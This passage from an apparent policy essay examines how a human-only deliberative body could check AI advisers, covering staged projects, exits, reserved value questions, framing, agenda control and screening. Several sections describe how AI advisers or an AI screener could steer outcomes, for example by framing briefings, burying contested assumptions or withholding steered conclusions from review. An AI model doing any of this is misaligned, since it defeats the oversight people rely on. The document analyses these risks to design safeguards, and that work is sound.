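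A society can withhold legal force from contracts, permits and laws until the body has ruled. This doesn't stop someone from releasing a modified organism or publishing a dangerous design, so those acts also need a penalty. The penalty can be realistic, unlike the one a random audit needs. When everyone can see who acted early, a fine somewhat larger than the gain is enough, provided the person can pay it.

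A patient person can split a project into stages that each look reversible. Suppose a project costs 100, brings benefits of 120 when complete, and then does permanent harm of 50. Its net value is −30. Now suppose people build it in four equal stages and decide before each one whether to continue.

| Stages already built | Cost still to come | Net value of finishing |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | −30 |
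| 1 | 75 | −5 |
| 2 | 50 | +20 |
| 3 | 25 | +45 |

After two stages, it makes sense to finish a project that nobody should have started. The permanent harm still lies in the future, so its supporters can truthfully tell the body that nothing irreversible has happened yet. (This differs from splitting a decision to stay below a stakes threshold, because here the order of the parts matters more than their size.)

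American courts have struggled to decide when the irreversible commitment occurs. In *Conner v. Burford* (1988), a case about oil and gas leases on more than a million acres of national forest in Montana, one appeals court held that a lease was already an irreversible commitment unless the government had kept the right to forbid all drilling on the land. Another appeals court had ruled a year earlier that an agency could sell leases and leave the full review until a company wanted to drill. In 2025 the Supreme Court made it easier to consider projects separately when it ruled that regulators approving an 88-mile railway in Utah didn't have to study the oil drilling that the railway would encourage.

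The *Conner* approach seems better for an unassisted body, because it depends on what the government can still refuse. The body could also test whether each stage would be worth its cost if the later ones never happened. In the example, the first stage costs 25 and brings no benefit on its own, so people would build it only if they expected to continue. In that case, the body should examine the whole project before the first stage begins. Supporters could try to pass this test by inventing a separate use for each stage, such as claiming that a road serves a few villages, but the use would have to be plausible.

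### Exits that nobody can use

People can also avoid the rule by promising that a decision can be reversed. A city might hand its welfare decisions to an AI system under a contract that it can cancel with 30 days' notice. After five years, the city has dismissed the staff who used to make the decisions, thrown away the old forms and rewritten its regulations to suit the software. The city still has the right to cancel, but doing so would stop welfare payments.

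Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age*, call the general problem foreclosure. A government that builds an algorithmic system into welfare, policing or public health also limits what its successors can practically do. Engin and colleagues consider this a failure of legitimacy, because future citizens will live under an arrangement they had no part in choosing and can't easily change. They therefore include irreversible consequences among their reasons for reserving certain decisions for humans.

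The burden of proof could fall on whoever claims that a step is reversible. That person would have to publish an estimate of what reversal would cost and find an independent firm willing to do it at that price. American coal companies already have to guarantee funds to restore the land before they start mining, although the guarantees can turn out to be too small. This works less well for changes in the law or in people's values, because no firm can promise to restore the earlier state.

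The burden of proof also has to be fairly light for ordinary decisions. If even 1% of people failed to prove that their decision was reversible, the body would have far more questions than it could decide. So it makes sense to require proof only for decisions with fairly high stakes.

Rehearsing an exit gives better evidence than estimating whether it would work. The city could switch off its welfare system for a week each year, or have staff decide a random 2% of cases by hand every month, which would also preserve their skills. If staff couldn't cope, the body would know that the exit no longer existed. Some tests should be unannounced, because officials might prepare specially for a test they knew about. A rehearsal isn't possible for an exit such as bringing back an extinct species, but nobody could plausibly promise that exit anyway.

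Approvals could also expire. To renew a five-year permission, the city would have to show that it could still leave. But supporters of a policy often win renewal once people depend on it. The US Congress set several surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire in 2005, then made most of them permanent in 2006 and kept extending others until 2020. Renewals also take up the body's time. If it approves 50 new proposals a year and all of them come back every five years, renewals will take 50 of its 100 places from the sixth year and all 100 from the eleventh. So only a minority of approvals should expire, or a smaller panel should handle routine renewals.

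An end date can be dangerous in an agreement between rivals. If one side has become much stronger by then, it can demand better terms. As the date approaches, both sides may race to strengthen their positions, and the agreement could collapse before it expires. However, Forethought gives the Antarctic Treaty of 1959 as a success, because its provision for a review after 30 years arguably let governments sign without knowing what the continent's resources were worth.

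### Deadlines

An adviser that can't hide that a step is irreversible can say there is no time to ask. In the numerical example, it could claim that delay costs 41 instead of 10, or it could exaggerate the chance of success. If that chance is $p$, acting now is worth $200p - 100$ and waiting is worth $100p - 10$, so acting now is better only when $p$ is above 90%. The adviser would therefore have to raise the estimate from 60% to just over 90%, which may not be hard if nobody has tried anything similar.

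Some deadlines are real, as the example of the United States and China shows, so the body can't ignore them all. It can ask who set the deadline. A company can usually extend an offer that it says ends on Friday, but nobody can extend the deadline created by a spreading virus. People can also take temporary measures while they wait, such as closing a border for a month or paying a small sum to keep an offer open. If an emergency leaves no time even for this, people will have to act under rules that the body set in advance. Someone who invented a deadline should face a penalty afterwards, but by then the step taken to meet it may be permanent.

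### Changes that nobody decides on

The hardest cases involve *accumulation*, in which many small decisions together produce an effect that none has alone. Suppose that 3,000 hospitals, one by one, let an AI system decide which emergency patients to treat first, and stop training nurses to do it. Each decision is reversible on its own, because the hospital could hire trained nurses from the others. But once all 3,000 have switched, there are no trained nurses left to hire, so the country can't easily go back.

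Engin and colleagues make a related argument about government by algorithm. A person can appeal a single welfare decision, but a system may disadvantage a whole group in a way that shows only across many decisions. A predictive policing system that keeps learning from its own results can entrench the same patterns of enforcement for years. Recommendation systems can gradually narrow the information that citizens share. In each case, the overall effect may be unintended, and an official who reviews the decisions individually may find nothing wrong.

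Hanson describes the same process in society as a whole, and an irreversibility rule that applies to single decisions would not prevent it. A limit on the total would help in some cases. The government could let hospitals switch freely until 60% of them had done so, then require the body's approval for any more. The country would then have to decide while it still had trained nurses. The limit has to be low enough to leave time for several months of deliberation, and hospitals might rush to switch before it takes effect.

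This only works for changes that somebody has thought to count. People can count hospitals, but it is much harder to measure whether citizens are losing the habit of arguing with each other, or whether their moral views are becoming more alike because they consult the same few advisers. Engin and colleagues call for continuous monitoring by institutions that combine machines with human judgement, since people alone can't follow millions of decisions. An unassisted body could rule on the patterns such an institution found, and could keep perhaps ten of its 100 places for them. But AI would then help choose which patterns the body saw, and an adviser that was causing a slow change could leave it out.

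## Should some subjects, such as basic values, be reserved for it?

A society could designate certain *reserved subjects*, which only the unassisted body may decide, and let people settle everything else with AI help. Unlike random audit, a stakes threshold or an irreversibility rule, this approach selects questions by what they are about. The usual candidates are questions about basic values, such as how much the interests of animals or future people count, or when liberty should give way to safety.

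One ruling on a basic value can govern many later conclusions. If the body decides how much weight public projects should give to people born a century from now, its ruling affects every dam, railway and reactor proposed afterwards. There are also few questions this general. If a society listed 50 of them and had the body reconsider each every ten years, they would take up only five of the body's 100 places a year.

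### Ends for citizens, means for experts

The philosopher Thomas Christiano has defended this kind of division of labour since the 1990s, as a way to reconcile democracy with modern policy's need for experts. *Values only voting* (2017), a Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog post on his proposal, explains that citizens would have to master economics, sociology and political science to know which policies work. They have other jobs, so Christiano asks them only to choose society's aims and leaves the means to legislators and their expert advisers. In *Christiano's Deliberative Expertism and Choice Architecture* (2015), Ivanković writes that these aims include "all the non-instrumental values and the trade-offs between those values". The trade-offs matter because a vote for both liberty and safety gives experts little guidance unless the public also decides how much of one it would give up for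 the other.

Christiano separates basic values from other subjects because people have no agreed way to identify a moral expert. He accepts that some people may judge moral questions better than others. But if the state officially gave those people more power, it would publicly favour some citizens' interests over everyone else's.

Citizens also need some way to tell whether the experts are pursuing the aims that citizens chose. For this, Christiano relies on chains of people who partly understand each other's work. An economist explains a policy to an analyst, who explains it to a politician or journalist, who explains it to the public. If they all consult the same AI adviser, the chain provides much less of a check.

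In *Futarchy*, Hanson also separates values from means, and leaves the means to betting markets. Elected representatives would define national welfare and measure it afterwards, while speculators bet on which policies will raise it. Each proposal would have two markets, one in which bets count only if it becomes law and one in which they count only if it doesn't. The proposal would pass if the first market clearly predicted higher welfare than the second. Hanson (2013) argues in *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?* that markets are good at combining scattered information and that democracies often fail at it. A society could keep this design but replace the speculators with AI advisers.

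In BBC Focus (2009), Hanson suggested a welfare measure like GDP that also includes leisure, health and environmental quality. Suppose a four-day working week would lower output by 2 points and raise leisure by 3. If a point of leisure counts half as much as a point of output, welfare falls by 0.5. If they count equally, it rises by 1. Whoever sets that weight therefore largely decides the policy before any betting begins.

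The political scientist Robert Dahl made a related argument in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985). Democracies had left nuclear strategy to a small group of specialists, which Dahl saw as a modern version of Plato's idea that the wise should rule. He argued that such decisions require both technical knowledge and moral understanding, and that technical training doesn't provide the latter. A physicist can estimate how many people a warhead would kill, but she can't use physics to determine whether threatening to kill them is an acceptable way to prevent a war. In *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989), Dahl proposed that about 1,000 randomly chosen citizens could deliberate on a single issue for perhaps a year, advised by specialists.

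Dahl's argument is weaker against an AI that reasons well about ethics, the kind that Bentham's Bulldog would eventually put in charge. Christiano's argument holds up better because it requires only that people can't agree on who or what is the better judge.

Both arguments are about the right to decide, so they would apply even if the body rarely detected any steering. This matters for basic values because the body's members are especially likely to share any error about them that AI advisers have spread, and so to miss it.

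### Someone who can answer for the decision

Engin and colleagues reserve decisions for humans on different grounds. Their *non-delegable core* covers decisions that determine fundamental rights, use coercive power, have irreversible consequences, or need a moral judgement that nobody could fully specify in advance. A person has to take part in making these decisions, not just check the results afterwards.

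In the 1970s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum argued that computers should never make certain decisions because they lack compassion and wisdom. That argument gets weaker if computers improve. Engin and colleagues leave open whether AI decides better than people, and argue instead that legitimate authority requires someone who bears responsibility and whom others can punish, remove or overrule. They say software can't fill this role, however good its output is.

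They expect better AI to make the problem worse, because people find it harder to question a system that is usually right. They cite Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which the government gradually removed human review of automated debt notices. Hundreds of thousands of the debts were unlawful, and it took a Royal Commission to establish who was accountable.

Engin and colleagues argue that people don't make an AI's decisions just by writing the rules it follows, because the reserved decisions are exactly the ones that advance rules can't settle. They also reject having a second AI supervise the first, since somebody would still have to answer for the supervisor. The objection they consider strongest is that algorithms can be more consistent than officials, and easier to inspect and challenge. They accept that these are real improvements, but point out that none of them makes a person responsible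 for the decision.

A woman who has wrongly lost her benefits might prefer a system that makes half as many mistakes as an official, even though she could blame the official. Accountability is easier to defend if it also reduces mistakes, for instance because officials who could lose their jobs have a reason to look for errors. Whether it reduces mistakes enough is an empirical question, which Engin and colleagues deliberately leave aside.

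Their argument doesn't support an *unassisted* body in particular. They want people and machines to work together, and they hold that a government also fails the public if it refuses to use a system that would clearly improve its services. So the responsible person may consult AI as much as she likes. She could be accountable for a decision and still have been steered into it, as many of the analysts in Anthropic's trial were.

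The core is also far too large for the body to decide case by case. It includes child protection referrals, for example, and English councils received more than 600,000 in the year to March 2024. The body could only make general rules for such cases. But if Engin and colleagues are right that rules can't settle them all, officials would still have to judge each case, and the body could take a few that its rules fit badly.

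### What laws and companies already reserve

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based *solely* on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects, such as the refusal of a loan. The right does not apply if a contract requires such a decision, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents to it.

Courts have had to work out how much a person must do before a decision is no longer "solely" automated. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered how Uber deactivated drivers after its software had flagged them for fraud, and found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic. Later that year the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit agency's automated score can itself be the decision if the lender relies heavily on it. The second ruling is the more useful precedent for an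 unassisted body, because it treats preparing a decision as part of making it.

California's ban of September 2026 is narrower and prevents employers from leaving a decision to fire someone to AI alone. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement isn't a treaty, and it leaves both countries free to use AI to detect an attack or recommend a response. A president with ten minutes to decide might have little information beyond what the AI provides.

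AI companies mostly haven't announced which decisions they will keep for people. Anthropic is considering mandatory human approval for some research decisions, but hasn't said which ones. Pistillo and colleagues want governments to make companies disclose a list, which could include starting a large training run, deploying a model, weakening the oversight of AI agents, and shutting agents down. Companies would also report every case in which an AI made one of these decisions anyway. To test whether human approval is genuine, companies could mix deliberately flawed proposals with real ones and publish how often people reject the flawed ones.

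All of these rules reserve the final decision but let AI do the preparatory work. Many people seem to want the same in their own lives. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 289 American adults about 45 uses of AI agents, from planning trips to emotional support. Respondents were often happy for an agent to do much of a task if a person stayed involved or had the last word. An unassisted body would need a much stricter reservation than any of these rules. Its supporters would have to explain why approval by a well-advised person isn't enough, and their best answer is probably Anthropic's 86%.

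### Value judgements inside factual work

Reserving basic values is practical only if people can tell questions about values from questions about facts. The philosopher Richard Rudner cast doubt on this in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never completely proves a hypothesis, so scientists have to decide how much is enough, and Rudner argued that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. They should demand more evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects.

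Suppose that approving a dangerous drug does harm $H$, and banning a safe one does harm $C$. If the drug is dangerous with probability $p$, a ban does less expected harm when

$$p > \frac{C}{C+H}.$$

If approving a dangerous drug and banning a safe one are equally bad, a regulator should ban the drug when $p$, the probability that it is dangerous, is above 50%. If approving a dangerous drug is 99 times worse, the regulator should ban it when $p$ is above 1%. So two experts who both put $p$ at 10% could disagree about whether the drug is "safe" without disagreeing about any fact.

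Another philosopher, Richard Jeffrey, replied in 1956 that scientists should just report $p$ and let others decide. That would be a good rule for anyone who briefs an unassisted body, but estimating $p$ can involve the same kind of judgement. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) describes how pathologists examined slides of liver tissue from rats that had eaten dioxin, a toxic pollutant. Some slides were borderline, and other experts who re-examined the slides in later years counted different numbers of tumours. Counting the doubtful cases as tumours makes regulators less likely to miss a real danger but more likely to restrict something harmless.

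Many ordinary words also mix description with evaluation, as Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002). Calling a ruler cruel both describes what he did and condemns it. "Poverty" is similar. If being poor means having less than 60% of the median income, doubling everyone's income leaves the poverty rate unchanged, but if it means falling below a fixed income, the rate drops sharply. Putnam thought the distinction between facts and values had some use, but he denied that every judgement falls neatly on one side of it.

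### How a discount rate settles a moral question

Economists use a *discount rate* to compare costs and benefits at different times. At a rate $r$, a loss of €1,000,000 in 100 years counts today as

$$\frac{1{,}000{,}000}{(1+r)^{100}}.$$

Suppose that a government could prevent the loss by spending €100,000 now.

| Discount rate | Value today of the future loss | Is prevention worth €100,000? |
|---|---|---|
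| 1% | €370,000 | Yes |
| 2% | €138,000 | Yes |
| 2.5% | €85,000 | No |
| 4% | €20,000 | No |

The answer changes at a discount rate of about 2.3%. In a survey of around 200 experts that Moritz Drupp and colleagues published in 2018, 92% accepted some rate between 1% and 3%. An adviser could therefore get either answer by choosing a rate that most specialists would consider reasonable, and mention that choice only in a footnote.

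The rate isn't purely a moral choice either. A standard formula, which goes back to the mathematician Frank Ramsey, is

$$r = \delta + \eta g.$$

Here $g$ is the forecast growth rate of consumption. The other two numbers are value judgments. $\delta$ is the rate at which people's wellbeing counts for less just because they live later, and $\eta$ measures how quickly the importance of extra money falls as people get richer.

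The British government's *Stern Review* of climate change (2006) used roughly $\delta = 0.1\%$, $\eta = 1$ and $g = 1.3\%$, so $r = 1.4\%$. The economist William Nordhaus used about $\delta = 1.5\%$, $\eta = 2$ and $g = 2\%$, so $r = 5.5\%$. The loss of €1,000,000 is worth about €249,000 today at Stern's rate and €4,700 at Nordhaus's. With Nordhaus's growth forecast and Stern's values, it would be worth about €125,000. So the difference in forecasts halves the result, and the difference in values then divides it by more than 25.

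An unassisted body could decide $\delta$ and $\eta$ and leave $g$ to economists, but Nordhaus would probably have objected to that division. He chose his numbers so that $r$ would match the returns people earn on investments, which he regarded as evidence about the real economy rather than a moral view. People can thus disagree about whether a question concerns values at all, and the body's jurisdiction would depend on the answer.

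### Values that change with the facts

The body can't decide questions of value without learning facts. In 2021 a team led by the philosopher Jonathan Birch reviewed more than 300 scientific studies and concluded that octopuses, crabs and lobsters can probably feel pain or distress. The British government then extended its animal welfare bill to cover them. Someone who had always opposed needless suffering, but saw no reason to care how people kill lobsters, might change her mind about lobsters after reading the review.

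People can also be wrong about what their own values require. Ivanković cites the philosopher Emma Bullock's example of a Muslim patient who refuses an intravenous drip because he wrongly believes that his religion forbids it during a fast. A body that only recorded his refusal would get his values wrong.

One could try to settle questions about basic values by asking what members would value if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned well. Joe Carlsmith examines this idea in *On the limits of idealized values* (2021). There are many ways to imagine a better-informed version of a person, depending on what she learns, in what order, and which changes to her count as improvements. These versions might end up with different values, and Carlsmith doubts that anything independent of her own attitudes makes one of them the right one, so at some point she may have to choose among them herself.

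If he is right, no perfectly neutral briefing could bring out the body's "true" values. Whoever plans the reading could choose among several verdicts, each of which the members would sincerely endorse. Members can still ask how the planner made that choice. If the planner opened with the pictures of lobsters in boiling water because of the effect they were known to have, and the members would object if they found out, the planner has steered them.

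### Calling a moral question technical

The easiest way to keep a question of value away from the deliberative body is to describe it as technical. Political scientists call the wider practice *depoliticisation*. Matthew Flinders and Jim Buller (2006) distinguish several tactics. Politicians can hand a decision to an independent agency, commit themselves to a formula, or persuade the public that there is no real choice, for example because of globalisation.

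Such arrangements can be honest. Since 1997 the British government has set an inflation target and the Bank of England has chosen the interest rates to meet it, which is close to Christiano's division between ends and means. But when inflation is too high, the Bank also has to decide how fast to bring it down, and a faster fall usually means more job losses. The Bank therefore makes some of the choices between ends as well as choosing the means.

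An AI adviser can depoliticise a question without any change to the law by calling 2.5% a "standard modelling assumption", which is arguably true. Evading a reserved-subject rule this way takes far less effort than splitting a project or hiding a merger. Conversely, a company that wants to delay a competitor's railway could call the choice of route a matter of justice between regions and demand a ruling.

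The best reply is to require analysts to publish the value-laden numbers they use, along with the point at which each would reverse the recommendation. For the project above, they would have to state on the report's first page that prevention is worthwhile at any discount rate below 2.3%. Readers could then see that the result depends on a contested choice. A large economic model may contain thousands of numbers, so the requirement should cover only those where another defensible value would change the recommendation. Critics also need access to the model, because its authors have little reason to look hard for such numbers.

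The body could go further and fix the most widely used numbers itself. This would stop advisers from choosing a convenient discount rate for each project, but they could adjust other estimates instead. If the body set the rate at 2.5%, an adviser who wanted the government to pay for prevention could raise the estimated loss from €1,000,000 to about €1,180,000. Other experts could at least compare that estimate with similar ones, even though nobody can check a forecast for the next century against the outcome. The adviser would also have to make a factual claim that could be wrong.

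### Writing the briefing

Even if the body is given a question of value, whoever writes the factual briefing may decide the verdict. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When they described the safer option as saving 200 people, 72% chose it over a gamble with the same expected number of survivors. When they told another group that 400 people would die under the same option, only 22% chose it.

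Christiano's experts provide facts, work out policies, and may reject aims that conflict with science. Ivanković objects that someone who understands how wording affects people can also influence which aims the public seems to have chosen. Ivanković thinks a realistic theory of democracy has to accept that someone always arranges how people see their options, and should treat these "democracy architects" as a kind of expert with a defined role.

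Keeping AI out of the drafting doesn't prevent biased framing, since human authors can frame a question too. A society could ask two teams with opposing views to write the briefing together, or to write one each. It could also give two panels the same facts in different words. In panels of 50, a difference as large as Tversky and Kahneman's would mean about 36 votes for an option in one panel and 11 for the same option in the other. This would show the organisers that the answers mostly reflected the wording, and they could then show both versions to a third panel. Using three panels would triple the cost of a question, so it makes sense only for values that affect very many later decisions.

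### Controlling what a ruling means

Someone who loses before the body, or expects to, can ask it for an abstract principle and then control how others apply that principle. Suppose the body rules that hospitals should give priority to patients with the greatest need. One patient will die within a week without treatment, which would give her two more years. Another is in no immediate danger, but treatment would give him ten more years. She comes first if "need" means how badly off someone is now, but he does if it means how much someone could gain. An AI adviser that settles on one meaning could apply it in thousands of hospitals and truthfully report that it was following the ruling.

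Human institutions have the same difficulty. The US Constitution has promised "the equal protection of the laws" since 1868. The Supreme Court ruled in 1896 that racially segregated railway carriages were compatible with this promise, and in 1954 that segregated schools were not, although the words hadn't changed.

In 2002 NICE, which advises the health service in England on which treatments to fund, set up a Citizens Council of 30 members of the public to deal mainly with questions of value. In 2006 most members supported a "rule of rescue", under which the health service may spend unusually large sums to save identifiable people from imminent death. NICE decided not to adopt the rule, because the money would have to come from other patients. It gave its reasons openly, and they may well have been good. But NICE also chose the council's questions and decided how its answers should affect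 particular treatments, so the citizens had much less influence over ends than the arrangement suggested.

A similar problem could arise in the method that *AIMED* (Rivelli, 2025) proposes for ethical deliberation with AI. Human experts first supply a principle, such as a strong version of the precautionary principle. A language model then turns it into several precise rules, and a committee of different people, working without AI, accepts, amends or rejects them. Committee members must defend their choice with their own argument and can't cite the AI's output as a reason. These safeguards are useful, but if every rule the model offers rests on the same narrow reading of "precaution", the committee may never consider other readings. The committee could reduce this risk by writing at least one rule of its own before it sees the model's.

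The unassisted body can make its principles harder to distort by deciding concrete cases along with them. In the hospital example, it could rule that the dying woman comes first, then vary the numbers until its answer changes. If it would still choose her when the man stood to gain 20 years, but not 40, an adviser has much less room to reinterpret "need". Rivelli's philosophical reason for working this way is that applying an abstract norm takes judgement about the particular situation. But vivid cases can mislead. Members moved by one patient's story might adopt a rule whose harm to other patients outweighs its benefits.

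Unforeseen cases will still come up. When people disagree about how a ruling applies to one of them, the body should make the final decision, not an AI adviser or government department. The losing side would have an incentive to dispute everything, so the body could limit itself to disputes in which the two readings would lead to different decisions for many people.

Even that might take up a lot of its time. Suppose the body fills all 100 places in its first year with new rulings, and each ruling leads to a fresh dispute once every ten years on average. Disputes would take 10 places in the second year and more than half of the 100 by the eighth. A smaller panel of former members could handle the simpler disputes, and the body could withdraw old rulings that cause more disputes than they settle. Reserving fewer subjects would also help. The 50 basic questions would lead to only about five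 disputes a year, and the regular reviews would take another five places, leaving 90 for everything else.

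## Who decides whether a question falls within the jurisdiction?

The *screener* is the person, body or system that decides whether a question meets the jurisdiction rule. Three of the four rules need a screener that can judge a question's stakes, reversibility or subject. The fourth, random audit, only needs someone to keep the register.

People could do this screening, though its volume makes AI the obvious candidate. If a trained reader spent half an hour on each of the 1,000,000 conclusions, the work would take 500,000 hours a year, or about 280 full-time staff. At €60,000 each, they would cost €17 million, half of what the body itself would cost if it spent four days on each question. An AI system would do the same job for very little money, so a government looking for savings would probably replace the readers first.

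If an AI screener chose which questions reached the body, the check on AI advisers would itself depend on AI. A screener that shared the advisers' aims could send the body 100 conclusions that nobody had steered and hold back the ones the advisers had. The members would deliberate carefully without AI, find nothing wrong and reassure everyone. AI companies already use roughly this arrangement, with software selecting the few agent transcripts that human reviewers see.

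Advisers could also screen questions informally by telling users when a decision is too important to settle in a chat. Forethought recommends this, and tested current models in several scenarios. In one, an executive at an AI company is about to divide computing power between teams, at a time when AI does most of the company's thinking. The models' responses mostly went straight to the details of the teams' requests and didn't address whether one person should settle the matter in a meeting. The tests were exploratory and took a couple of days, but they suggest that nobody should count on advisers to refer questions upward.

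### Measuring the screener's power

A *bit* is the amount of choice in picking one of two options, so picking one item from $N$ takes $\log_2 N$ bits. Someone who chooses one essay for you from a library of ten million exercises about 23 bits of choice, the equivalent of 23 yes-or-no decisions. A screener who picks 100 questions from 1,000,000 exercises

$$\log_2 \binom{1{,}000{,}000}{100} \approx 1{,}470 \text{ bits}.$$

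In a fair lottery the screener exercises none, because her wishes make no difference to the result.

A clear rule leaves the person choosing the docket with far fewer than 1,470 bits of choice. If 90 questions obviously belong on the docket and she picks only the last ten from 100 borderline cases, her choice accounts for about 44 bits. If she marks 10,000 questions as eligible and a lottery picks 100 of them, it accounts for about 665 bits.

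These figures are upper limits on the screener's influence, not estimates of it. They depend on how many different dockets she could produce, regardless of how much better or worse one is than another. An honest screener who ranks every question by its stakes uses all 1,470 bits without steering anything, but leaving out the one question that matters to a dishonest screener may take only a single bit. The measure is still useful for comparing designs because it doesn't require knowing the screener's motives.

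If the organiser of a lottery could secretly repeat the draw until she liked the result, she could hide a question more easily than promote one. Since 99.99% of draws leave out any particular question, she would almost never have to repeat the draw to exclude it. To include it, she would need about 10,000 draws on average, which corresponds to about 13 bits.

### Keeping questions off the agenda

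Political scientists have argued about this kind of power since the early 1960s. In *Who Governs?* (1961), Robert Dahl studied decisions about redevelopment, schools and party nominations in New Haven. He looked at who got proposals adopted and found that different people had influence in each area. A year later, Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz objected that he had overlooked people who could stop a proposal from being considered. Baldwin notes in *The Faces of Power Revisited* that their article became the most cited in the *American Political Science Review* between 1945 and 2005. Baldwin also thinks the article was unfair to Dahl, who had used six measures of influence and discussed several cases of the kind it described.

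*Decisions and Nondecisions* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1963) describes "nondecision-making", in which people with power manipulate a community's values, myths, institutions and procedures so that others decide only "safe" issues. This could happen to an unassisted body without its noticing. It might issue 100 thoughtful rulings a year on parking, school uniforms and hospital visiting hours, and never receive a question about who controls the advisers.

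Questions can be kept from the body without anyone intending it. The 1962 article, as quoted by the course provider FutureLearn, says a group has power if it "consciously or unconsciously" creates or reinforces barriers to public conflict over policy. An AI screener trained on ten years of earlier dockets would probably keep leaving out whatever those dockets left out. *Nondecisions and Power* (1975) criticises the concept for failing to separate covert control from a general bias in how a community does politics. The two need different remedies, because a society can dismiss an official who hides questions but has to change the screening method if the training data are narrow.

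Dahl made control of the agenda one of his criteria for a democratic process. In *and a Response*, a 1979 reply to a critic, he holds that citizens alone should decide which matters they will and will not settle democratically. He called this "final control". In later work he allowed citizens to delegate decisions as long as they can take the power back. So they don't have to read a million entries themselves, but they must be able to replace whoever does. An AI screener that nobody knew how to do without would fail Dahl's test even if it had chosen well so far.

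O'Flynn and Sood argue in *What Would Dahl Say?* that existing citizens' bodies do badly on this criterion. The government of British Columbia asked a citizens' assembly to recommend a new electoral system, but required it to keep the legislature at 79 seats. That ruled out systems that need more seats to work well, including one that might have provided the local representation most members seemed to want. Danish consensus conferences, in which citizens assess new technologies, let participants help set the agenda and choose the experts, but somebody else picks the technology. O'Flynn and Sood partly blame funding, since the organisations that pay for these events usually want an answer to a particular question.

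### Take it or leave it

The screener may also choose the proposal that the body votes on. Romer and Rosenthal's *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (1978) analyses votes in which only one official can make a proposal and voters can only accept or reject it. If they reject it, they get a fallback that the law has fixed in advance.

Suppose software decides 20% of a country's welfare claims. The body would like it to decide 50%, and the ministry would like 90%. Assume the body minds being 30 points above its ideal as much as 30 points below. It will then accept anything up to 80%, because 80% is no further from 50% than the present 20%. The ministry proposes 80% and wins, although the body would have chosen 50% if it could have amended the proposal.

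| Fallback | Most the body will accept | What the ministry gets |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 90% |
| 20% | 80% | 80% |
| 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |

The proposer can extract more when the fallback is worse for the body. Romer and Rosenthal's example is school budgets in Oregon, where voters had to approve any spending above a legal limit based on what the district had spent in 1916. In some districts that limit was zero, so the schools risked closure if voters said no. The model predicts higher budgets there than in similar districts with an adequate limit.

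If a city's permission to run an AI welfare system expires after five years, and welfare payments stop unless it is renewed, the deliberative body has to accept almost any renewal the city offers. Romer and Rosenthal made the same point about a proposed American law that would have made Congress reauthorise federal programmes at least every five years. The law was meant to cut waste, but they thought it could strengthen the agencies if overloaded committees stopped examining essential programmes closely. A better fallback would be a short extension on the old terms, although a city that likes those terms would then have no reason to offer new ones.

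The model assumes the proposer knows exactly what voters will accept. Officials usually have to guess, so they leave some margin for error. An AI system that has talked to thousands of similar people could guess more accurately and so offer the body less.

Repeated proposals can be even more powerful. Suppose three members have each secured €30 million for their regions, and a chairwoman who wants all €90 million for her own project can keep making proposals, each of which needs only two votes out of three to pass.

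| Proposal | Member A | Member B | Member C | Chairwoman | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 31 | 31 | 0 | 28 | A and B |
| 2 | 32 | 0 | 1 | 57 | A and C |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 87 | B and C |

Each time, two members gain a little and vote yes, and the chairwoman ends up with €87 million. These members are short-sighted, but foresight wouldn't necessarily protect them. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) proves that a proposer who adapts each proposal to the result of the last vote gets her favourite outcome from any starting point, even if voters anticipate what she will do. The proof requires a condition on people's preferences that holds when they are dividing money or when policies differ in several ways.

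The unassisted body needs the right to amend proposals, make its own, and declare a matter closed. These rights slow decisions. Romer and Rosenthal point out that a controlled agenda always produces a decision and saves voters effort, whereas a body of 50 people who can all propose amendments might still be debating on day 20.

### A body that picks its own cases

The US Supreme Court chooses nearly all the cases it hears. According to its *2025 Year End Report on the Federal Judiciary*, it received 3,856 cases in the term that began in October 2024 and heard argument in 73. That is about one in 53, while the unassisted body would take one in 10,000.

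Under the *rule of four*, the US Supreme Court takes a case if four of its nine justices want to. A minority can therefore put a question on the docket that the majority would prefer to avoid. The equivalent in a body of 50 would be 23 votes. Since the main danger is that questions are never taken up, a lower bar would be better, perhaps ten votes, with a limit on how often each member can cast one. Otherwise five groups of ten could each fill the docket with their own concerns.

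The justices don't all read every petition. Since the 1970s most of them have pooled their law clerks, so that one clerk reads each petition and writes a memo for all the participating justices. For much of the 1990s and 2000s, eight of the nine took part. The exception, John Paul Stevens, thought that clerks were cautious about recommending cases because they would be embarrassed if a case proved unsuitable, while few people would notice if they recommended against a good one.

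When justices share a reader, a mistake is also more likely to go uncorrected. If each reader has a 20% chance of missing an important case, independently of the others, nine separate readers would all miss it about once in two million times. If eight justices rely on the same memo and only one has his own reader, both readers would miss it 4% of the time. Real clerks have similar training and would miss similar things, so nine of them would be less reliable than this calculation suggests. Still, an AI screener would leave all nine justices relying on a single reader.

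Justices sometimes vote strategically on which cases to hear. *Deciding to Decide* (1991), which the political scientist H. W. Perry based on interviews with justices and clerks, describes "defensive denials", in which a justice votes against hearing a case that she thinks the lower court got wrong because she expects the Supreme Court to make matters worse. The court rarely explains why it turns a case down, so outsiders can't tell strategy from lack of interest. Members of an unassisted body could also vote strategically. If 20 of them want strict limits on AI advisers and expect to lose, they have a reason to keep the question away from their colleagues for now.

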